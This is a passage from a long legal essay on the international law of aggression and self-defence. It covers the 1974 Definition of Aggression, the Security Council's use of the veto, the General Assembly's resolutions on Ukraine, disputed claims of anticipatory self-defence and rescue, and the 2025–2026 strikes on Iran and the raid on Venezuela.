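A defence lawyer could argue that these words bring in the whole resolution. Article 8 of the Definition requires readers to interpret its provisions together, so a court that applies the rule on armed bands should also apply the clause that qualifies it. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor could answer that the negotiators copied the parts they wanted and left Article 7 out, and that a vague reference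 to a resolution cannot create a defence.

The defence has the better argument on the wording, since the negotiators could have cited only Articles 1 and 3. But a judge who accepted that argument would still have to choose between the two 1974 readings of Article 7. The article might help a minister accused of arming a liberation movement, but it is much less likely to help one who sent an army. No court has yet decided the matter.

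### Donetsk and Luhansk

On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised two separatist "people's republics" in eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, as independent states. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited the 1970 declaration to defend the decision. He said that Ukraine's government had not represented all the people on its territory since the change of power in 2014, and so could not rely on the declaration's protection of territorial integrity.

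Three days later Russia invaded Ukraine, claiming to act in collective self-defence at the request of the two republics. The argument works only if Donetsk and Luhansk were states, and for that Russia relied on its own recognition of them. The Soviet Union had done much the same with its puppet government in Finland in 1939.

In September 2022 Russia staged votes on joining Russia in the occupied parts of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. On 30 September President Putin announced the annexation of all four regions, citing the Charter's principle of self-determination. He had earlier compared Donetsk and Luhansk to Kosovo. In 2010 the ICJ had found that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not break international law, but it did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede. It also did not suggest that another state could fight a war to help a region secede.

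The General Assembly condemned the invasion as aggression on 2 March 2022, by 141 votes to 5. In October it declared the annexations invalid by 143 to 5. The votes do not show every government's reasons, but several objections to Russia's self-determination argument were strong. Donetsk and Luhansk were not colonies, and in 1991 more than 80 percent of voters in each region had supported Ukraine's independence. Russia had controlled the separatist areas since May 2014, as the European Court of Human Rights later found, so the "people" asking Russia for help were largely speaking through a body that depended on Russia. Russian troops also attacked Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres from either region. A referendum that an occupying army organises during a war also cannot show what people freely want.

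Some of the countries that rejected Russia's argument had been colonies. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, told the Security Council on the day of the recognition that colonial powers had drawn Africa's borders and split many peoples between countries. He said African states had kept those borders because redrawing them along ethnic lines would have meant endless wars.

### Who is a people?

International law has no agreed definition of a people. Forcese thinks the most one can plausibly say is that a people is a community that sees itself as having a shared identity and is connected to a territory. But that describes Catalans and Kurds as well as the people of Angola. Telling them apart means asking whether their government represents them, and the two sides are usually fighting over that question. Canada's Supreme Court could answer it for Québec in 1998 because the facts were clear. It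 held that the people of Québec took full part in Canadian politics and so had no right to secede without Canada's agreement.

During decolonisation the General Assembly avoided much of this problem by keeping a list of territories that did not yet govern themselves. From 1960 it presumed that a territory belonged on the list if it was geographically separate from the country that ran it, and ethnically or culturally distinct. It added Goa that December, a year before India invaded. Anyone applying Article 7 could look up Goa's status without ruling on the dispute between India and Portugal.

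Deciding which territories to list was still a political decision, however, only made earlier, and Portugal never accepted the list. The list was also incomplete. It left out East Pakistan, which was both separate and distinct, because East Pakistan had become independent as part of Pakistan. And the list shows only that a people has the right to choose its future, not what it would choose. Goa's inhabitants had that right, but India made the choice for them.

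Without such a prior decision, whoever applies an exemption for "peoples" has to decide the dispute themselves. To avoid this, the exemption could cover only the people's own resistance, and perhaps the supplies they receive, but never a foreign army or the annexation of territory. Under that rule, India's invasion of Goa and Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have counted as aggression, and nobody would have had to decide who was a people. India's invasion of East Pakistan would also have counted as aggression unless India could prove self-defence. That result is harder to accept, but mainly because the Pakistani army was killing civilians on a huge scale, which would have mattered just as much if the Bengalis had not legally been a people.

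## What happens when the Security Council has to name the aggressor?

Article 39 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council the first say on which state is the aggressor. The 1974 Definition lets the Council excuse an act on its list of aggressive acts under Article 2, or treat an unlisted act as aggression under Article 4. The Council could therefore decide that a short raid by tanks was too minor to be aggression, but that a cyberattack on a country's power stations was aggression, even though the list does not mention cyberattacks.

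The United Nations report on the Assembly's 1971 debate shows that delegates disagreed about this freedom. One found it contradictory to give the Council a definition as guidance and also let it extend the definition. Another thought the Council's freedom would help to stop an aggressor from twisting a flexible text. A sceptic remarked that in 26 years nobody had shown that the Council failed to identify aggression because it lacked a definition. The Council has neglected the 1974 Definition since it was adopted, which supports the sceptic's view.

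Some lawyers think the Council has less discretion than its behavior suggests. Pezzano (2024), in *La agresión y los deberes del Consejo de Seguridad*, argues that it has a duty to identify aggression and act on it. He notes that under Article 39 the Council "shall determine" whether aggression exists, whereas Articles 41 and 42, on sanctions and military action, use only "may". He also cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges, who said in 1995 that an act of aggression is easier to determine by law than a threat to the peace, which is a more political concept.

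The record of the San Francisco conference contradicts Pezzano's claim that the Council has a duty to name the aggressor. The committee chose to leave the Council "the entire decision" on what counts as aggression. Pezzano answers that it made this choice because no definition existed, and now one does. But the committee also feared that if the Council had to act automatically in every listed case, it might use force too early, and a definition does not remove that danger. Pezzano admits that the Council behaves as if it had no such duty, and no court can order it to vote.

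### How a veto becomes immunity

A permanent member that attacks another state can veto a finding of aggression, so it does not have to persuade the Council to excuse the attack under Article 2. It can also veto a finding against a friendly state.

In April 1981, a draft resolution would have declared South Africa's occupation of Namibia and its attacks on neighbouring states to be acts of aggression. The United States, Britain and France vetoed it. The following January, Jordan proposed a similar finding against Israel, which had extended its law to the Golan Heights, Syrian territory it had occupied since 1967. The draft quoted the Definition's clause on annexation and won the nine votes it needed, but the United States vetoed it. The US delegate said she did not believe an annexation had taken place. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members voted for a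 draft deploring Russia's aggression, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

The Council sometimes has a better reason not to name an aggressor. In December 1955, Israeli troops raided Syrian positions near Lake Tiberias and killed 62 people, by Pezzano's figures. Syria asked the Council to find that Israel had committed aggression. The French delegate replied that the raid fell just short of Article 39 because it had lasted only a few hours and was not meant to start a general war. Syria withdrew its draft, and the Council condemned the raid without calling it aggression. Article 2 of the Definition later allowed for this kind of judgment.

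### Aggression in Angola, a breach of the peace in Kuwait

The Council has used the word "aggression" in about two dozen resolutions, most of them about attacks by white-ruled Rhodesia and South Africa on their neighbours. It chose a milder term for some of the largest invasions.

| Event | Resolution | The Council's term | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea, 1950 | 82 | Breach of the peace | Recommended military help for South Korea |
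| South Africa attacks Angola, 1975-76 | 387 | Aggression | Called for compensation |
| Mercenaries raid Benin, 1977 | 405 | Armed aggression, with no state named | Urged states to guard against mercenaries |
| Israel bombs the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia, 1985 | 573 | Armed aggression | Recognised Tunisia's right to reparations |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 1990 | 660 | Breach of the peace | Imposed sanctions, then authorised war |
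| Uganda and Rwanda occupy parts of Congo, from 1998 | 1304 | Threat to the peace | Demanded withdrawal |

In these cases the Council used the word "aggression" when it was taking little other action, and avoided it when it was supporting a war. It could adopt the word in 1976 and 1985 partly because doing so had few consequences. The UN Security Council's *1906th Meeting* (1976) records that Kenya had complained on behalf of the African states about "the act of aggression committed by South Africa", and that the Council adopted that wording as the title of the agenda item. The Western permanent members abstained on the 1976 resolution, and the United States abstained on the 1985 resolution about Tunisia. In 1981, the Western permanent members vetoed a draft that expressly invoked Article 39.

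Most scholars say that the Council has never formally determined an act of aggression under Article 39. Pezzano agrees and treats the Council's condemnations of aggression as political labels. In several cases the Council had already classified the situation as a threat to the peace or a breach of it, and it kept that classification. In the resolution on Benin, it condemned mercenaries without attributing the raid to a state, although under the Definition only states can commit aggression.

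The Council came closest over Kuwait in September 1990, when it condemned Iraq's "aggressive acts" in Resolution 667. It was responding to Iraqi troops entering foreign embassies there and seizing people inside, not to the invasion itself. The Spanish text uses "acts of aggression", which Cuba's delegate found excessive because the Council had not used the expression even for the invasion. Attacks on embassies are not on the 1974 list, but the Council did not mention Article 4, and Pezzano doubts that it meant to make a new finding.

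### Why the Council avoids the word

The simplest reason the Council avoids the word "aggression" is that it can use its powers without it, so members who want sanctions can choose the term that attracts the fewest objections. Vera Gowlland-Debbas, an international lawyer whom Pezzano quotes, adds that the Council has seemed unwilling to attribute guilt in its findings and has preferred more neutral language. Permanent members that send troops abroad probably also dislike creating precedents that could be used against them.

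Kuwait lost little from the milder wording, because the Council also recognised its right of self-defence, authorised other states to expel the Iraqi army, and later held Iraq liable for the damage. A victim that gets only the milder wording is worse off.

### Going to the General Assembly

The Council was able to act in Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August, and on 3 November the General Assembly adopted Resolution 377 A (V), known as Uniting for Peace, to prepare for future vetoes. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly then considers the matter at once and may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly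 is not sitting, nine members of the Council or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session. Permanent members cannot veto the Council's request, because it counts as a procedural decision.

Chinese troops had entered the Korean War and were driving the UN forces south when the Soviet Union vetoed a draft Security Council resolution calling on China to withdraw them. On 1 February 1951, in Resolution 498 (V), the General Assembly found that the government in Beijing "has itself engaged in aggression in Korea". The vote was 44 to 7, with 9 abstentions. India voted against because it feared the finding would make a settlement harder. In May the Assembly recommended an arms embargo on China. Armistice talks began in July and took two years.

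After the United States vetoed a Council resolution on the Golan Heights in January 1982, the Assembly took up that case too. In Resolution ES-9/1 it declared Israel's decision an act of aggression under both Article 39 and the 1974 Definition. Pezzano argues that the Assembly can make such a finding because aggression exists in law whether or not the Council has identified it. This is a persuasive case for the Assembly's power to make the finding, but the Assembly cannot order sanctions, and Israel kept the Golan Heights.

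### Ukraine in 2022 and 2025

Two days after Russia vetoed the draft on Ukraine, the Council referred the matter to an emergency session of the Assembly. Russia voted against the referral but could not block it. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly adopted Resolution ES-11/1 by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. It deplored "in the strongest terms" Russia's aggression against Ukraine and demanded that Russia withdraw.

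The Assembly quoted the 1974 Definition in the resolution's preamble, which it had not done for decades. It did not use the word "determine" or cite Article 39, but Pezzano thinks the quotation is enough to make the resolution a finding of aggression in the Charter's sense. The resolution is strong evidence of how most governments classified the invasion, but Russia did not withdraw its forces.

Three years later, on 24 February 2025, the Council adopted its own text on the war, Resolution 2774, by ten votes to none. The United States had drafted it. The Council mourned the loss of life in the "Russian Federation-Ukraine conflict" and implored "a swift end to the conflict", but did not mention an invasion, an aggressor or Ukraine's borders. Russia vetoed European amendments and voted for the unamended text. Britain and France could have vetoed it but abstained, along with Denmark, Greece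 and Slovenia.

On the same day, the Assembly voted 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions, for a text that again called the war a full-scale invasion by Russia. The United States voted against it. Supporters of the Council's text could say that it might help a mediator who needed both governments at the table, but the fighting continued throughout 2025.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and took him out of the country. At an emergency Council meeting two days later, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the raid a "law enforcement operation", according to Just Security. Colombia and others condemned it, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called it an "act of aggression". But a month later nobody had proposed a resolution in the Council or taken the matter to the General Assembly,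 according to the *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

Governments had done more in similar cases during the Cold War. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it vetoed a Council draft that deplored the invasion, and the Assembly then adopted a similar text by 108 votes to 9. After the American invasion of Panama in 1989, the United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft, and the Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20. Nobody tried the Assembly in 2026, although the veto does not apply there. Security Council Report suggests that some European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine, while China and Russia were unlikely to act without a request from Venezuela, whose new leaders had to deal with Washington.

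On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran's retaliation included missile and drone attacks on Arab states in the region. The Council met the same day. China and Russia had asked for a meeting on what they called an "unprovoked and reckless act of military aggression", according to Security Council Report. Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said his country had acted out of necessity, not aggression (Al-Monitor, 2026). The meeting ended without an agreed response (The Nation, *UN Security Council split as US and Israel defend Iran strikes*, 2026).

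Eleven days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on Jordan and the six Gulf monarchies but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. It determined that Iran's attacks were a breach of international law and "a serious threat to international peace and security". The preamble called them "armed attacks" and affirmed the right of self-defence against them, so the seven states did not legally need a finding of aggression.

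Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* that the resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. China said the text did not reflect the root cause of the conflict. A Russian draft that told "all parties" to stop fighting, without naming any, then won only four votes. Latvia said it voted against it because Russia was itself violating the principles it was asking others to respect.

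Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026) reports that 135 countries sponsored the successful resolution. That is good evidence that most governments thought Iran's attacks on its neighbours were unlawful, and they could be right whether or not the strikes that came first were legal. But the Council had not examined those earlier strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution on them. Russia and China vetoed a separate draft on 7 April, on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which eleven members supported, according to PBS News' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026).

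### The judges' silence on Uganda

No state can veto a ruling by the International Court of Justice, and the Court does not need the Security Council's permission to call something aggression. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of aggression for invading it, but in its 2005 ruling the Court called the invasion "a grave violation of the prohibition on the use of force" and did not call it aggression.

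Two judges objected in separate opinions. Bruno Simma asked, "why not call a spade a spade?" He thought that if any military action ever brought before the court deserved to be called aggression, it was Uganda's, and that the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases were almost insignificant by comparison. The Council might have political reasons for keeping quiet, he wrote, but a court exists to decide according to law. Nabil Elaraby agreed that Uganda's conduct met the 1974 Definition. He argued that a clear ruling would help deter future aggressors, and that the Council's responsibility for peace did not prevent the court from giving one.

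Simma's distinction between the Council and the court is sound. The Council may have to keep negotiating with an aggressor, whereas the judges were deciding a case about an invasion that had already ended. The majority could reply that using the word "aggression" would have changed nothing for the parties, since Uganda had to pay for the damage either way, a sum the court set at $325 million in 2022. But by not using it, the judges also passed up a rare chance to show what the Definition means in practice.

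### Does peace need silence?

The best case for the Council's discretion is that a ceasefire needs the agreement of the side that started the war. A government condemned as an aggressor may refuse to negotiate, and other states may feel bound to punish it when they would do better to mediate. The Council also has to act before the facts are clear. If it names the wrong state, it may turn other countries against the victim.

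But neutral wording can favour the invader. After Turkey landed troops in Cyprus in July 1974, the Council demanded in Resolution 354 that all parties cease fire. Alexander Orakhelashvili, a legal scholar, objects that this treated a state defending itself the same as the one attacking it. Pezzano accepts a ceasefire demand only if the Council also takes measures to restore peace, because otherwise the victim has to stop defending itself and gets nothing in return. Turkish forces advanced again in August and still hold the north of the island.

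The charge of selectivity is harder to answer. The Council may have kept its 2025 text on Ukraine neutral to keep negotiations alive, but that does not explain why it condemned Iran by name during a war and left out the United States and Israel. The difference follows the veto much more closely than it follows the needs of diplomacy. States that expect the Council to protect them whatever they do also have less reason to obey the rule.

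Much of the defence concerns how the Council should respond to aggression, and the best response may well be to wait or negotiate. But that does not mean the same fifteen governments should also decide whether aggression took place. Politis's committee separated the two questions in 1933. A court or an independent panel could establish who invaded whom and leave the response to the Council. The finding could still harm diplomacy, but talks began five months after the Assembly condemned China, which suggests that governments can negotiate with a state they have called an aggressor.

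## Can force be lawful as rescue or to prevent an attack?

A government that sends troops or bombers into another country against that country's will and without the Security Council's approval has only one generally accepted justification, self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments have tried to widen it by claiming a right to strike before the attack comes, and others by claiming a right to rescue another country's people from their own government.

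Suppose state B has threatened its neighbour A for years. In the spring B starts building long-range missiles. One night in the autumn its crews fuel them and receive orders to launch at dawn, which they do. On the strictest reading of the UN Charter, A may bomb the launch sites only once the missiles take off, because Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers would let A strike during the night, because the attack is imminent. A few would let it strike in the spring, because the threat is developing.

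Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, described the same three positions in an article reported by Middle East Eye. He wrote that most international lawyers consider it "legally untenable" to use force against a threat that is not yet imminent. Force against an imminent attack has much wider support. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, accepted it in 2005 and said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council. The ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment expressly left open whether force against an imminent attack is lawful.

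The strict reading is the easiest to apply, since radar can detect a missile in flight, but A has to let B strike first. To act during the night, A needs to know about an order that only B's commanders and perhaps A's spies have seen.

### The *Caroline*

Lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack usually cite an incident from 1837. A steamboat, the *Caroline*, was carrying supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed the river at night, killed two men, burned the boat and sent it towards the falls, according to Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020).

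Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, told Britain in 1841 that it had to show a "necessity of self-defence" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test in 1842 but claimed the raid had met it. According to Lawfare, an American site on national security law, the two sides agreed on the law and left their disagreement about the facts unresolved.

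The *Caroline* case is an odd basis for a rule about future attacks, because the ship was already supplying the rebels and international law did not yet ban war. The formula owes much of its authority to later use. The Nuremberg judges applied it to Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway in 1940 to prevent an Allied landing, and found that Germany had not planned the invasion to stop an imminent landing. They also rejected the argument that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act, reasoning that international law could never be enforced unless others could investigate such claims.

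*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra 2026, Carnegie Endowment) distinguishes two modern readings of "imminent". Under the first, the attack must be about to happen. Under the second, the victim may act at its "last window of opportunity" to prevent an attack, even if the attack is further off. The second reading makes sense if another state has clearly decided to attack and the victim does not know the date. Without proof of that decision, this reading is hard to tell apart from a right to strike at developing threats.

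### Iraq's reactor and the 2002 doctrine

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel said that Iraq meant to build atomic bombs to use against it, and that bombing the reactor later would have spread radioactive material over the city. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike twelve days later as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

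Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes the American view at the time that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify defensive force. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The vote is therefore strong evidence that governments thought this strike was unlawful, but it does not show that they all ruled out ever using force against a weapons programme.

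President George W. Bush's government moved towards a wider right to use force before an attack in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt because terrorists and hostile states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. This removed most of the limit set by imminence, because a government could treat the lack of visible preparations as a reason to strike.

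When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, they justified the invasion mainly by citing earlier Security Council resolutions. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised that international law recognised no right to pre-empt a danger that was not imminent. After the invasion, inspectors did not find the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that the two governments had described.

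### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 about 200 Israeli aircraft attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites just over a week later, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Israel told the Security Council that it faced an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Just Security noted that Israel did not cite Article 51.

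An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, makes the last-window argument for Israel's strikes on Iran. It argues that Israel acted as a last resort because Iran had openly declared that it meant to eradicate Israel, had repeatedly attacked it in pursuit of that aim, and was close to having nuclear weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* also defends the strikes as a response to an imminent attack.

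Terry Gill, a professor of military law, disagreed in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He thought even a generous test required persuasive evidence that Iran could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, had taken concrete steps towards one, and could be stopped only by force. Experts disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb, Gill found no public sign that it was preparing to use one, and it was still in talks with the United States. On those facts, only a right to strike at threats that were still developing would make the attack lawful.

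Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, agreed that no such right exists, but argued in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025) that the war had begun long before June. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and groups it supported had been attacking Israel since October 2023. They thought Iran's support for these groups might amount to "substantial involvement" under Article 3(g) of the 1974 Definition. If so, Israel was escalating an existing war of self-defence and did not have to prove a new attack was imminent, though the escalation still had to be necessary and proportionate.

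Milanovic objected that the occasional missile from Hezbollah or the Houthis could not make it necessary to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership. He also pointed out that Israeli leaders had described their purpose as stopping a future nuclear attack. The main weakness of the ongoing-war argument here is that the missiles might justify force against the people firing them, but attacking the nuclear programme needs a separate justification.

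### The American case for the 2026 war

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that Israel was about to strike anyway and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces. By that reasoning, two allies could create their own justification for using force, because one could plan an attack and the other could join it to prevent the expected retaliation. Rubio later withdrew the explanation.

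The fullest American argument appeared on 21 April in the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Reed Rubinstein, the department's legal adviser, relied on an existing armed conflict rather than an imminent attack. He argued that Iran and the groups it supported had started the conflict through decades of attacks on the United States and Israel, including more than 100 on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. The ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused the conflict, he said, because nobody had agreed to end it and all sides kept preparing to fight.

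Rubinstein also argued that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate. He thought the operation would pass those tests anyway. He added that Israel had asked for American help, so the United States was also acting in collective self-defence.

A detailed reply in Just Security noted that Trump had announced in June 2025 the "Official END" of the war, and that in October the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on either country since then. He cited a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, but Egan had discussed only imminence, and only in fights with armed groups. Omani mediators had said talks with Iran would continue the following week, so the United States had not run out of peaceful options.

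The reply's main legal objection was that Rubinstein had confused the law on how armies must behave in an armed conflict with the law on when a state may use force at all. Under the law on conduct, the capture of a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict. This low threshold makes sense for protecting prisoners from the first day of fighting, but it would be dangerous as permission to attack. Russia was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine before February 2022, and few people would say that this made the full invasion lawful.

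The critics have the better argument. A ceasefire does not require a state to ignore new attacks, but it would protect nobody if either side could resume a major war whenever it doubted that the last one had properly ended. Iran, which had also claimed self-defence in June 2025, could have used the same reasoning to bomb Israel without warning. The claim about helping Israel does not solve the problem, because the United States could join in Israel's self-defence only if Israel had the right to use force.

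### Lawyers and governments

In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Shany and Cohen found the ongoing-war argument harder to make for the 2026 attack because of the ceasefires of 2025 and the damage already done to Iran's nuclear programme. They focused more on why so many Western governments refused to condemn a war that most international lawyers thought illegal. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy, however, rejected the war's legality.

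Shany and Cohen suggested two explanations. Governments might regard the war as illegal but legitimate, or they might be reviving the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, under which a state could do almost anything it thought necessary to survive. Shany and Cohen thought both ideas were open to abuse but had become more attractive because the Security Council had failed to deal with Iran.

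Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton rejected both justifications, rescue and prevention, in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). They argued that a state that breaks a rule to improve it should propose a new rule that other states may use too. The United States and Israel had not done so, nor had they asked the UN Security Council or the General Assembly for approval. Few countries have the military power to benefit from a right of self-preservation, while most depend on their neighbours respecting the ban on force.

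Kenneth Watkin, a former senior lawyer for the Canadian forces, defended the ongoing-war view in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He argued that lawyers who judge each attack separately miss the larger conflict. But he thought necessity and proportionality might apply throughout a war, and that the changing American explanations made them hard to satisfy.

Dannenbaum and Hamilton are right to be cautious about the governments' silence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, supported the aim of keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons but later called the operation inconsistent with international law. Other governments may have liked the goal, or feared the United States, without wanting to change the law.

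### Kosovo and the responsibility to protect

The phrase "illegal but legitimate" comes from a different kind of case, NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. In 1998 and early 1999, Yugoslav and Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians from their homes in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. After peace talks failed, NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days, until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution to authorise it. But the Council also rejected, by 12 votes to 3, a Russian proposal to demand an end to the bombing.

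An independent commission set up on Sweden's initiative concluded in 2000 that NATO's war over Kosovo had been illegal but legitimate. It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, and legitimate, in the commission's view, because diplomacy had failed and the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. But the expulsions had grown much worse after the bombing began, so even whether NATO rescued people depends on what would have happened otherwise. The verdict also gives little guidance to a government considering the next war, because the commission reached it after the fighting had ended.

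Kosovo and the failure to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda led governments to look for a clearer rule. At a UN summit in 2005, they agreed that every state has a responsibility to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act collectively "through the Security Council", case by case, if a state was "manifestly failing" to do this and peaceful means were inadequate. Because such action goes through the Council, any permanent member can still veto it.

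The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011. NATO kept bombing until the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, fell, and Russia and China complained that it had gone beyond its mandate. They later vetoed several draft resolutions on Syria.

### Britain's conditions for Syria

Britain claims that, to save lives, a state may sometimes use force without the Security Council's approval. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later Britain, France and the United States fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites.

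The British government set three conditions, which D'Alessandra quotes. There must be convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme and urgent suffering on a large scale. There must be no practicable alternative to force. The force must be necessary, proportionate and strictly limited in time and scope to relieving that suffering.

The strikes lasted one night, so Britain had a good case on the time limit. Its case on the evidence was weaker. International inspectors had not yet visited Douma when the missiles landed, and Russia claimed that the chemical attack there was staged. The inspectors' organisation did not formally blame the Syrian air force until January 2023. At the time of the strikes, Britain could cite years of well-documented suffering in Syria but no independent finding about the attack that had prompted them. D'Alessandra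 notes that few states accept the British position.

The 2026 war on Iran would not meet these conditions. In January, while Iranian forces were killing thousands of protesters, Trump promised that help was on its way. The killing had peaked about a month before the bombing began, so D'Alessandra thinks the war could at most have punished Iran for it, which would also be unlawful.

### Russia's genocide claim

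On 24 February 2022 President Putin said Russia was invading Ukraine to protect people who had suffered eight years of genocide by the Ukrainian government. Ukraine sued Russia two days later at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention. It asked the judges to rule that it had not committed genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk, and that Russia could not lawfully use force based on a false accusation.

On 16 March the court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations. The judges said they had seen no evidence to support Russia's allegation. Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 the court decided that it could rule on whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not on whether the invasion was lawful. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had lied about genocide and invaded on that pretext, this would not in itself break the Genocide Convention.

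The case shows how a government can abuse a right of rescue, and how little a court may be able to do about it. The judges took less than three weeks to say that they had seen no evidence, which is fast for a court, but by then Russian troops had reached the outskirts of Kyiv.

### The seizure of Maduro

The United States defended its raid on Caracas in January 2026 as law enforcement, which is neither self-defence nor rescue. It had charged Nicolás Maduro with drug offences and took him to New York for trial. A government needs another country's consent to arrest a suspect there.

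The rule applies even if the suspect is guilty. Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, from Argentina in 1960, and the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation to Argentina. The raid on Caracas involved far more force. Watkin defends the war on Iran, but he called the raid aggression "under the guise of law enforcement". He added that US Justice Department lawyers had cited his book to support the point that the raid created an armed conflict, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an arrest.

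Argentina, Peru and Ecuador supported the raid. Some governments said they were watching events and urged respect for the law, while others condemned the raid as unacceptable. A government can welcome Maduro's removal without accepting that any state may use its army to enforce its own arrest warrants.

### What an enforcer would have to verify

Anyone who had to decide whether to allow such force would need different evidence for each claim.

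| Claim | Facts to verify | When | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an attack | A sufficiently grave attack, and who carried it out | Within hours or days | The victim, radar and satellite operators, investigators at the site |
| Attack is imminent | A decision to attack, the means to do it, and no peaceful way to stop it | Before the strike | Intelligence from more than one state; mediators |
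| Threat is developing | What the opponent is building, and whether it will later attack | Before the strike, though nobody can confirm a future decision | Weapons inspectors on capability; no reliable source on future intentions |
| Defence of an ally | The ally's own right of self-defence, and its request for help | Before joining the fighting | The ally, plus independent evidence of the attack on it |
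| Rescue | Mass killing under way or about to begin, no alternative, and force limited to stopping it | Before the intervention, and again throughout it | Survivors, UN investigators, aid workers, satellite images |
| Arrest abroad | Consent to the operation | Before the raid | The government of the territory |

When a state claims self-defence before it has been attacked, the hardest fact to establish is its opponent's intention. In June 2025 the UN's nuclear inspectors could report that Iran was breaking its obligations, but that did not show that Iran had decided to attack anyone. The state that wants to strike usually has the best evidence of such a decision, but it also has an interest in exaggerating that evidence and may refuse to reveal its sources. An enforcer could ask to see the evidence in secret and separately ask mediators whether talks had really failed.

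A rescuer can usually show more evidence than a state that claims to be preventing an attack, because mass killing leaves witnesses, graves and refugees. It is harder to judge whether an intervention would save more people than it killed. An enforcer would also have to keep checking the intervention's aim after it began, since a campaign to protect civilians can turn into one to remove a government, as it did in Libya.

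If missiles are about to launch, a state may have no time to show its evidence to anyone else before it strikes, and the enforcer could only examine the claim afterwards. But the United States spent weeks moving forces to the Middle East before 28 February 2026, which was long enough to show its evidence first.

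## What did the Kampala amendments make a crime?

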